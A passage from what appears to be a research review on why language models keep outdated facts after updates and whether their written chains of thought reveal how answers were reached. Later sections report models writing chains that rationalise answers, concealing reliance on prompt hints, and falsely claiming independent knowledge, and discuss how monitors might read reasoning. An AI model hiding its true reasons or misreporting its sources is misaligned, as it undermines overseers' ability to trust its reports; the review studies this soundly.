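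Errors were less uniform on two benchmarks from other researchers, with only 1.4% of errors on BABILong and 25.9% on Entity Tracking exactly matching an earlier state. On questions about changing preferences, 82% of Qwen's errors were old preferences when it answered freely, but only 29% when it chose from a list, though its accuracy was about the same. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide this failure.

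Long reasoning helped on simple updates. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length, answered all 36 correctly.

Newer models often failed when they had to work out the current value themselves. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software builds between 16 slots, then asked which item ended up in a particular slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and 13 wrongly, and reached its output limit on the other 9. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final contents of every slot.

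These failures may have a different cause, although the researchers present them as a harder form of the same problem. In the simple task, the prompt states the current value next to the variable's name, whereas in the logs the model has to calculate it through a long series of moves. In one written trace, Opus followed the correct item backwards through 210 moves and then named the wrong slot at a single step, which looks like a slip in a long calculation.

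All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had once been in the slot, but this is weak evidence of stale binding. There are only 16 items, and they change places hundreds of times, so almost any wrong item will have been in the slot before.

Frontier models also handled shorter histories well. In another part of CICM, models had to book venues or schedule meetings under requirements that changed over 24 or 96 instructions. Four reasoning models each chose the best current option on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The rest of their responses were cut off, failed or had an invalid format, and none was a clear choice based on old requirements.

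### Whether the current value is still there

For the internal measurements, Guo and colleagues used 1,200 dialogues about preferences in food, music and learning style. They trained a probe to identify the current preference from the final layer's hidden state, choosing among 21 possible values. When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave the current value 3.2% to 6.4%, about what guessing would produce.

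The models had therefore not lost the update, although it was slightly harder to read when they failed. After adjusting for prompt length, the probe's probability for the current value was about 7 percentage points lower on failures than on correct answers. The loss was larger in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, where the probe gave the current value a probability of 81% just after the update but only 35% by the final question. Evidently, the update can weaken inside a model that also fails to select it.

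The researchers then measured what share of the attention to old and current values went to the old ones. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. In five models, conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values even when the models answered correctly, so the shift alone doesn't produce an error.

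Qwen's 19.4 points may also partly reflect how the researchers built the dialogues. In half of them, the user later says "I am still thinking about" the old preference while comparing options, which a reader could reasonably take as a change of mind. Dialogues with this remark produced 507 of Qwen's 589 old-value answers but only 75 of its 471 correct ones. Comparing failures with successes therefore mostly compares dialogues that have the remark with dialogues that don't, and the adjustment for length doesn't remove that difference.

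In a follow-up, when the reminder said explicitly that the old preference was no longer current, Qwen's accuracy on those dialogues rose from 12.3% to 62.5%, and GPT-4o's from 79.7% to 98.5%. But moving a clearly outdated mention closer to the question, while keeping the messages identical, still raised Qwen's rate of old-value answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either position.

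### Which components change the answer

The replacement experiments use the simple assignment lists, which don't contain the ambiguous reminder. The researchers took 120 lists that Qwen got wrong and gave the earlier assignments different variable names, which produced matching lists that Qwen got right. The numbers and their positions stayed the same, but the old numbers no longer belonged to the variable in the question.

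They measured the gap g between the model's score for the current value and its score for the old one, then calculated how much of the lost gap each replacement restored:

R = 100 × (g after replacement − g in the failed run) ÷ (g in the successful run − g in the failed run)

If g is −2 in the failed run, +2 in the successful run and 0 after the replacement, then R = 100 × 2/4 = 50%.

| Component replaced in Qwen2.5-7B | Gap restored |
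|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |

The result for late hidden states is the least informative, because by then the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so copying those states comes close to copying the answer. The result for the keys is more informative. Changing only how the old assignments matched the question closed about half the gap, while replacing the current assignment's key made the error worse. The successful runs therefore did better because the old entries competed less, rather than because the current entry matched better.

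Pythia-160M is small enough for the researchers to test every attention head. They used one set of examples to select heads that favoured old values, then removed those heads while running the model on a different set. This corrected 38.4% of old-value errors. Removing random sets of heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average, with the middle 95% of results ranging from 0.8% to 29.9%. Removing the selected heads therefore corrected more errors than removing nearly all the random sets, but its advantage over some of them was much smaller than the average suggests.

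One of Pythia's attention heads shows the fault more directly. It gave the current value 57% of its attention when the model answered correctly, but only 8% when the model answered with the old value. When the head did attend to the current value, the information it passed on favoured the right answer about equally in both cases. Replacing selected inputs to the head's keys restored 75% of the gap in answer scores, compared with 6% for random inputs.

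When the researchers corrected the match by repairing the key at the moment of the update, the model answered 92.8% of the failed cases correctly if the question came immediately. The same repair worked in only 8.7% of them if the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came first. So a model can handle an update correctly when it arrives and still return to the old value later.

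### How old values compete

A head divides its attention among tokens with a function called softmax. If assignment i has matching score sᵢ, its share is

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

where T controls how strongly differences in score affect the shares. With one current value and four old values, all with equal scores, each gets 1/5 of the attention. The current value gets 20% and the old values together get 80%, even though none of them matches the question better than the current one.

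A better match increases the current value's share, but enough old values can cancel the increase. If the current value scores Δ higher than each of k equally scored old values, its share is 1/(1 + k·e^(−Δ/T)). The last column below uses Δ/T = 2.

| Old values | Current value's share, equal scores | Current value's share, with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 20% | 65% |
| 16 | 6% | 32% |
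| 64 | 2% | 10% |

Guo and colleagues use this calculation, in a simplified one-layer model, to explain how a model can keep the current value and still fail to select it. Their model copies each value with a probability equal to its share of the attention. But in the experiments, the real models always chose their most probable next token. Under that rule, a current value with 10% would still be chosen over 64 old values with 1.4% each. An error requires at least one old value to outscore the current one on its own. Adding old values makes this more likely if their scores vary, but their total attention doesn't show whether any one of them outscores the current value.

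Position can give an old value that advantage. Many models represent position by rotating queries and keys, so a matching score can rise and fall with distance. In the researchers' example, the score repeats every ten positions. The odds favour a current value at distance 1 over an old value at distance 5 by about 6 to 1. Moving both five positions further away reverses the odds, although the current value is still more recent. Real heads combine many such rotations and can learn to favour recent values, so the example shows only that representing position this way doesn't guarantee that preference.

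### Redirecting attention

If a model uses old values because it attends to them too much, shifting its attention to the current value should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues wrote a program that finds the current and old values in a dialogue. In selected heads, they added β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted β from those of the old ones. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by e^(2β). If the current value and four old values start with equal scores, setting β = 1 raises the ratio from 0.25 to about 1.85, and the current value's share of their combined attention from 20% to 65%.

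They compared this with a plain reminder that stated the current value just before the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 960 test dialogues for the first five models and on a similar set for the last two.

| Model | No help | Redirected attention | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
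| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

For the first five models, the researchers adjusted β for each dialogue. This corrected about 90% of the old-value errors and kept at least 98% of the answers that were already right. Redirecting attention in random heads, or to random positions, didn't help. The last two models used a fixed β and a different way of choosing heads, so their weaker results don't show that the method fails on larger models.

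Llama-3.1-8B still got about a third of the dialogues wrong when a reminder gave the right answer immediately before the question. Repeating an update evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

The method is limited as a practical repair. The program has to find the answer before it can direct attention to it, so a developer could just output that answer instead. The method also works only on dialogues with predictable wording and requires access to the model's internals. The researchers tested it only on direct questions with answers of at most eight tokens, so it's unclear whether it would keep a model using the current value throughout a long chain of thought.

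A successful repair also doesn't prove that attention caused the original error. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear difference in attention between failures and successes, yet redirecting its attention corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors. Pushing a model strongly enough towards the right value can compensate for a fault elsewhere in the model.

### When the old fact comes from the weights

In the John Farrell question, the context never mentions the Red Sox. That old employer comes from the model's stored knowledge, so there is no old text to take attention away from. Researchers first looked for attention heads that retrieve such facts. They gave models a false statement, such as "London is the capital of Poland", followed by a question about the same fact.

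*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identified "memory heads", which favour the stored answer, and "in-context heads", which favour the prompt's answer. Turning down a single memory head switched more than 80% of the predictions to the prompt's answer. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranked all of a model's heads by their importance for each answer and labelled the top 5% in each ranking as memory heads or context heads. It located the conflict where the model combines the outputs of these heads.

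Later work found that a head's role depends on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) examined the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when a single sentence contradicted the stored fact. When a whole passage supported the false claim, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead. Removing one of these two raised it by 0.13 in the first case and lowered it by 0.17 in the second.

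Combining interventions was also unreliable. In an experiment meant to restore the stored answer, changing the single best component raised the answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changes in early layers alter what later components do.

Small changes in wording also shift the balance between memory and context. In *Memory vs. Context?*, which repeated the capital-city tests on 31 models, starting a prompt with "Of course" instead of using a question-and-answer format changed Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. A map of memory heads made with one prompt format may therefore not apply to another. In every model family, however, the stored and supplied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

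Feed-forward layers are the other main candidate, because earlier research found that they store much of a model's factual knowledge. *ReDeEP* (2024) describes copying heads as carrying supplied text forward and feed-forward layers as adding stored facts. *ParamMute* (2025) found that certain feed-forward layers were more active when models gave answers that didn't match the context. Suppressing these layers made such answers less probable, which suggests that the activity helps cause them. But the activity measure only counts how many units are switched on, so it doesn't show which facts they supply.

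In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) describe in more detail how context and feed-forward layers interact. They tested models that accept both text and images, giving them written context that contradicted a known fact about a person, building or artwork. The question either named the subject or showed a picture of it. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture. The larger Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference between the two kinds of question.

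To find out why, the researchers prevented the tokens naming the subject from attending to the context, and the models shifted strongly towards the stored answer. Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers also restored the feed-forward layers' outputs from a normal run. The context had therefore worked largely by suppressing the feed-forward layers that would otherwise retrieve the old fact. Models take longer to recognise a subject in a picture than one named in text, so those layers have already retrieved the stored fact by the time the models connect the subject with the context.

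This account may also apply to multi-hop questions, though Paraselli and colleagues didn't test them. To answer the Farrell question, a model has to suppress his stored employer but still retrieve the stored sport of FC Groningen. With too little suppression, the model would go back to using the Red Sox as his employer. With too much, it might not be able to name the sport, which would resemble Cheng and colleagues' finding that models stopped using relevant knowledge once they had any context.

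It also seems easier to push a model towards copying than towards recall. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) steered a small model by adding or subtracting the average difference between its hidden states with relevant and irrelevant context. Making the model copy took about a tenth of the strength needed to make it recall, and worked at more positions in the prompt. But the copying prompts were sentences that don't answer the question, such as one stating that official logs include an entry for some name. A model that copies a name from such a sentence is following the context too readily, so this kind of steering wouldn't be a safe way to make models accept updates.

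### What writing adds to recall

Once a model writes down a stored fact, attention can return to it in the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) provides behavioural evidence that this matters in recent models. When a single false statement came before a question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the user then said that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models were less likely to follow false statements about popular subjects.

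The second prompt announced a disagreement, which gave the model a reason to judge between two sources, so the fall can't be attributed to the written answer alone. The model was also right to resist, since the statements were false. Still, the result suggests that recalling the old fact at the start of a chain of thought could make a model less likely to accept an update.

Chains of thought help models recall facts, even for questions that need no intermediate steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, mostly on questions about a single fact. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning let the models find correct answers they almost never produced without it.

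Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation, regardless of what the model wrote. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, the model's accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2% on one set of questions and 55.4% on another, compared with 20.6% and 45.7% without reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered.

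The facts in the chain helped too. The model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal after listing the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the chains, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. They call this effect, in which recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve, factual priming.

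False facts, by contrast, were associated with wrong answers. On the second set of questions, chains containing only correct facts led to a right answer 71.1% of the time, compared with 32.2% for chains containing at least one false fact. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared chains for the same question, the gap was smaller but still present.

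None of these questions involved an update, but the results suggest why reasoning can both help and hurt when a question does. Recalling facts about FC Groningen should help a model find the club's sport, but recalling facts about Farrell may lead it back to the Red Sox, because its stored knowledge includes outdated facts as well as current ones.

### Why a whole method persists

Most of this research concerns which value or fact a model selects. It explains little about why a model keeps a whole method that no longer applies. In the ReasoningTrap rabbit puzzle, for example, the model read that the rabbits were infertile and went back to Fibonacci growth anyway. No single token in the prompt holds the old method, and the method affects many steps of the chain. Old and new methods may compete as old and new values do, but experiments on attention to a variable's values don't show this.

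Training affects which method a model uses. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find inputs that make a given function produce a given output, rewarding it only for correct answers. On problems like those in training, the model worked backwards through the function in 85% of its responses and got about 90% of the answers right. On three harder sets, it worked backwards in fewer than half of its responses and otherwise tried to guess whole inputs by brute force. Its accuracy fell to 6% on the hardest set.

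The model had learned a good method but dropped it when the problems changed, which is the reverse of keeping an outdated method. Adding training problems with only one solution nearly doubled its use of the better method on the harder sets, even though the added problems resembled those sets less than the original training problems did. The experiment therefore links the choice of method to training, but it doesn't show what inside the model determines that choice on a particular problem.

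A probe could look for that choice, but it would need careful controls. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States* (2026) warns that when each type of reasoning comes from a different dataset, a probe can score well by detecting differences in vocabulary and layout. Similarly, a probe that compares original problems with altered ones could simply detect the changed condition.

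A better test would be to run the same altered problem many times and keep the cases where some chains use the old method and others use the new one. Researchers could train a probe to predict the method from hidden states just before the chains diverge, and check it on problems left out of its training. They could then copy those states from a successful run into a failed one. If the model switched methods but still stated the same facts, that would be evidence of an internal choice of method, separate from the choice of facts.

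## What the written chain reveals about how the answer was reached

Probes and component replacement require access to a model's internals, which most people who use or oversee a model don't have. They can compare the supplied context, the chain of thought and the answer. This can reveal a fault, but it often doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

### Four combinations of chain and answer

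After the update that moves John Farrell to FC Groningen, a model's chain and its answer can each be updated or outdated.

| Chain | Answer | What a reader can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | Association football | The chain and answer both fit the update | Whether the chain produced the answer |
| Updated | Baseball | The chain did not settle the answer | What did settle it |
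| Outdated | Baseball | The written reasoning does not use the update | Whether the chain produced the answer or only justified it |
| Outdated | Association football | The chain does not support the answer as an updated one | Whether the model bypassed the chain |

The clearest case is an updated chain followed by an outdated answer. The chain entails "association football", so something else must have led the model to answer "baseball". That could be a stored link between Farrell and baseball, an answer the model had settled on before it started writing, or a slip in the final field. Such a slip is also one possible explanation for the Cape Town example, in which an agent calculated that the trip would take too long and then marked it as feasible. The chain may still have made the right answer more likely, but not likely enough.

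On simple questions, models rarely seem to reject a false document in the chain of thought and then follow it in the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* searched 2,263 responses in which a model had followed a false document and confirmed only one such case. Each question concerned a single fact, so the count is weak evidence about agents working through long tasks.

An outdated chain with an outdated answer may still accurately describe what the model did, in which case a reader can see which step to fix. But the model could also have produced "baseball" first and then written the same Red Sox sentences to justify it.

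When the chain is outdated but the answer is right, what the chain reveals depends on whether the old and new facts lead to the same answer, as they did for the two presidents' spouses who were born in the same place. If they do, the model may well have followed its chain. But if the chain concludes that the Red Sox play baseball and the model answers "association football", it must have got the answer some other way, perhaps by reading it in the context. TRACK's gap between right answers and faithful chains includes both kinds of case.

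### How researchers test the link

Researchers test whether a chain produced an answer by changing a supplied fact, or by corrupting or deleting a step in the chain, and checking whether the answer changes. They can also add an influence to the prompt, then check whether the answer changes and whether the chain mentions the influence.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two 2023 papers that shaped later research. Turpin and colleagues showed that models can take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a chain that rationalises it. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the right answer. Researchers have since tried to measure how much individual steps affect the answer.

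### Changing a fact or a step

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models questions that take two to six lookups among facts in the prompt. All the names are made up, so stored knowledge can't help. For every step, they prepared a version with a different name and worked out which final answer it should lead to. Checking for that particular answer is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes at all, because a random disturbance would rarely produce it.

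They used only runs that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly, and intervened in several ways.

| Intervention | Answers that changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the step in the text | 88.2% |
| Replace the model's internal activity at the supplied fact, then let it write a new chain | 83% |
| Replace the internal activity at the written step | 76.9% |
| Replace the internal activity at a random position | 11.3% |

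The model therefore relied heavily on both the supplied facts and the steps it wrote. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also conclude that editing the text overstates this reliance by about 11 points, because replacing the internal activity had a smaller effect. But the effect may have been smaller because the replacement was less thorough. It changed the activity at layer 8 of 36, so information about the original name could still reach later words through the layers below, whereas a text edit removes the name completely.

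A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied on its steps much less. Replacing a step's activity produced the predicted answer 68.4% of the time on two-step questions but only 29.7% on six-step questions. Its chains were correct in all these runs, so a correct chain from a weak model is poor evidence that the model used it.

Tests that edit the chain can also underestimate how much a model relies on it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step. To add 111 and 435, for example, it writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed 511 to 611 in the second sum and checked whether the model then wrote 641. Across five kinds of step, the model gave the number implied by the edit 39.3% of the time on average.

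For the second addition, the rate was 21.1%. It rose to 73.3% when the researchers forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited sums. Attention patterns from other edited sums gave 14.7%, so forcing the attention patterns doesn't by itself explain the rise. The model apparently detects the wrong number and shifts its attention away from it, so the edit weakens the reliance it was meant to measure.

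These findings are compatible, because a wrong sum is easy to spot but made-up names are all equally plausible. An outdated fact is probably somewhere in between. If a tester inserts "the Red Sox employ Farrell" into a chain and the model still answers "association football", it may have ignored the chain, or it may have read the sentence, compared it with the update in the prompt and rejected it.

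Letting the model keep writing can help distinguish these. Kang and colleagues labelled 60 continuations by hand and found that 73.3% openly corrected the error, while 3.3% followed it to a wrong answer. In 13.3%, the model gave the right answer without accounting for the error. In the other 10.0%, it added an unnecessary step that made the error fit. One chain for 252 + 175 contained a planted 500, so the model subtracted 325 to reach 427. It could hardly have chosen 325 without already having the answer, so it was justifying the answer rather than calculating it.

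Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on a wider range of problems. They planted an error in one step of a chain that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table gives percentages for Gemma-2-9B.

| Problems | Accuracy before the test | Passed over the error | Corrected it openly | Reached a wrong answer |
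|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Only the last column is reliable, because an AI judge separated silent recoveries from open corrections, and rewording the judge's instructions changed the share judged silent from 4.0% to 89.2%.

Jia and Mu attribute the rise in wrong answers almost entirely to the difficulty of the problems, arguing that models rely more on their chains when they can't easily solve a problem without them. But the kind of error seems to matter more than they suggest. On BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, misleading sentences led to wrong answers at most 24.2% of the time, while changed numbers did so 64.5% of the time.

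They also argue that on easy tasks the chain reveals nothing about how the model reached its answer, because the model ignores it. The test doesn't show that the model ignores the chain. A model that recovers from a planted error can reach the answer without the original step, but it may still have used that step when the step was correct.

### Editing a checklist

People who oversee a model may want to correct its intermediate work and have the decision change accordingly. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether this works with twelve models on tasks where the intermediate work fully determines the decision. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric as true or false and adds up the points, so the total should change if someone flips an item.

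The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave a score that matched its rubric 83% of the time both before and after an edit. But when it had to trace a Python program and predict the output, its prediction matched its own trace 74% of the time and an edited trace only 17% of the time. The model could still see the program, so it could work out the output without relying on the trace. It was right to do so, because the edit had put a false value in the trace.

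True corrections are a better guide to whether oversight would work. Models generally followed these less often than they followed false edits, perhaps partly because the corrections fell on questions the model found harder. Somov and colleagues could make corrections only where the model's work was wrong, and they made false edits only where it was right.

When a tool calculated the decision from the checklist, most of the drop in the models' consistency after an edit disappeared. The models could evidently copy an edited checklist into a tool call even when they failed to work out the resulting decision themselves.

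### Deleting a step

Deletion is simpler than replacement because the tester doesn't need to prepare an alternative. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from chains by 16 models and asked for the answer again:

step necessity = sentences whose removal changes the answer ÷ all sentences

Necessity is the share of sentences in a chain whose removal changes the answer. If this is true of two sentences out of six, the necessity is 2/6 = 0.33. The paper also measures sufficiency, the share of sentences that give the original answer when shown alone.

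The necessity score for judging whether film reviews were positive was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 and 88.3% for o4-mini. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.7% on medical questions, and a 32B DeepSeek-R1 model scored 91.3% on school maths. Basu and Chakraborty call a chain "decorative" when its necessity score is very low and writing it doesn't improve accuracy.

One objection is that a removable step may be redundant but still accurate. In the Farrell chain, "FC Groningen employs Farrell" repeats an update that is still in the prompt, so the model has the information even if the sentence is deleted. If the sentence naming the club's sport is deleted, the model can recall the sport again. Both sentences could describe exactly how the model reached its answer and still score zero. The film review test has the same problem, because the review stays in the prompt. One review reads "very, very slow", which is clearly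 negative without any written analysis.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy can't explain such low scores. They argue that if a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes. But disrupting one route doesn't change the answer if another still leads to it. Two routes are therefore enough for a necessity of zero, and the model already has one of them because it can read the review directly.

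Some of the high scores are doubtful too. When o4-mini saw the film review and one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would have matched about half the time. The model probably failed to return a readable answer in most of these trials, and the test would count a missing answer as a changed one. On a news classification task, fixing the program that extracted answers lowered Claude Opus's necessity score from 73% to 3.5%.

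The low scores and o4-mini's high scores are therefore both weak evidence about whether a model's reasoning is honest. This also weakens the paper's claim that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their chains, since o4-mini is one of its main examples. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane avoided the problem of missing answers by replacing a step with an alternative that leads to a known answer, though a model with another route to its answer can still ignore the replacement.

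### Checking whether the chain mentions an influence

A third kind of test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its chain mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time, as Jia and Mu report. The rate depends on which text the researchers read. According to *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, the 2026 study *Lie to Me* found that reasoning models acknowledged such influences 87.5% of the time in their thinking but only 28.6% of the time in their visible output.

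Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain that doesn't mention a hint in the prompt may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They also tested whether a hint can affect the answer through a chain that never mentions it. They generated chains from prompts with and without the hint, then swapped the chains between the two prompts.

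The same method would work for an update. Let p be the probability of the updated answer:

direct effect = p(prompt with update, old chain) − p(prompt without update, old chain)

indirect effect = p(prompt without update, new chain) − p(prompt without update, old chain)

Suppose p is 0.05 with neither the update nor the new chain, 0.15 with only the update, and 0.75 with only the new chain. The direct effect is then 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.70, so the update works mainly through the chain.

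With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Chains that didn't mention the professor still carried part of the professor's influence. This contradicts the claim that such chains have no effect on the answer, but a reader still can't learn from them that the professor's opinion changed it.

The other argument in the paper is weaker. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled 16 chains per question from Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor reached almost 90%. They take this as a sign that single chains omit the hint for lack of room. However, the chance of at least one mention can only rise as more chains are sampled. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The AI judge that looked for mentions was also inaccurate. Only 36%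 of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

When a model is given new information, a chain that names the wrong source may be more of a problem than one that names none. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* used an automatic check on responses in which Llama 4 Maverick followed a false document. The check flagged 15.2% of them because the model seemed to claim that it knew the false fact independently. The figure is about 9% after allowing for false alarms. One document placed The Hague in Douglas County, and the model wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, although no such village exists.

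### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

The main experiment in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, published in May 2026, tests whether a model's reasoning changes when its answer does. It uses 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones, each paired with a document that gives a plausible wrong answer. The eight models include Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, with thinking on and off.

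There are four prompt conditions:

- The model sees its own earlier answer about a well-known subject, and the user then presents the document.
- The same exchange takes place about an obscure subject.
- The model has to answer only from the document.
- The model has to answer from its own knowledge, with a warning that the document may contain errors.

Each question appeared in three of the four conditions. The paper studies changed answers by comparing the second and fourth conditions. In 71 cases, all on obscure subjects, a model followed the document in one of these two conditions and rejected it in the other.

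An embedding model then scored how similar the two chains were. The average score was 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same, compared with 0.140 for chains about different questions. The paper divides 0.784 by 0.817 and reports that the reasoning kept 96% of its similarity when the answer flipped. It concludes that the argument in a chain mostly displays the model's knowledge, and that monitors should read the model's expressed confidence instead.

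Text similarity can't support that conclusion. Two honest chains with opposite answers could be almost identical. Both might state that the document places Farrell at FC Groningen and that the model's prior knowledge places him at the Red Sox, and differ only in which source they use for the answer. That difference would fully explain the decision but hardly change the similarity score. The paper doesn't measure how similar honest chains would be.

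The paper also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the chains, so that differences in framing would not affect the scores. But the question is whether a chain explains why the model relied on one source over the other, and that explanation would often appear in these phrases.

In the paper's main example, Claude was asked about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer whom the document calls a politician. Claude gave the same biographical facts whether it followed the document or rejected it. When it followed the document, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and when it rejected the document, it wrote that the claim didn't fit what it knew. The two chains' similarity score, 0.916, doesn't reflect the clear reason each gives for its decision.

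The two prompts also gave different instructions, so a model could change its answer because the user told it to rely on a different source, while having no reason to change its account of the facts. We would therefore expect high similarity from a model that follows instructions. This doesn't make the comparison between 0.784 and 0.817 unfair, because both figures compare the same two prompts.

The reasoning differed slightly more when the answer changed, and clearly more for GPT-4o. For that model, the similarity between the reasoning in each pair was 0.132 lower when the answers were opposite, though this is based on 12 pairs. In the five pairs that the paper examines closely, the model stated specific facts when the user presented the document after GPT-4o had already answered, and expressed uncertainty when it had to answer from its own knowledge.

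The evidence for relying on a model's stated confidence instead is weak. On obscure subjects, a model's confidence rating, from 1 to 5, predicted whether it would follow the document. But the rating explained only about 2% of the variation in whether the model had known the fact beforehand. For Claude, the relationship between confidence and decision reversed between prompts and nearly cancelled out overall. The models also gave their ratings after writing their reasoning, so a rating may partly reflect the decision they were about to state.

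A better test would hide the final answer and ask readers to predict it from the chain. If readers could reliably tell which source the model would follow, the chain's argument would be informative no matter how similar the wording was.

### Using edited facts to grade the tests

Researchers have many tests of faithfulness and need a way to check them. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) do this by editing facts in a model. They give one copy of the model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

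A good test should give the faithful explanation in each pair a higher score. A test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs for which it does so. Chance would give 0.5 if there were no ties. The table shows the diagnosticity of five tests that apply to chains of thought, first for Qwen-2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Simple facts | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.490, 0.465 |
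| Replace the chain with dots | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.515, 0.470 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.440, 0.550 |
| Paraphrase the chain | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.510, 0.535 |
| Compare which input words affect the chain and the answer | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.490, 0.540 |

No test did significantly better than chance on the multi-hop questions, which are closest to the Farrell question. On simple facts, the test that replaces the chain with dots did well for one model and much worse than chance for the other, so a test that works on one model may mislead on another.

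Some of the other grades in the paper look worse than they should because a tie counts as a failure. Suppose a yes-or-no test gives both explanations the same verdict in 90 of 100 pairs, favours the faithful one in 8 and the unfaithful one in 2. Its grade is 0.08, although it is right in 8 of the 10 cases where it distinguishes them. Ties had a large effect on the dots test, which scored 0.824 for Qwen on simple facts when it measured the change in probability, but 0.008 when it only recorded whether the answer changed.

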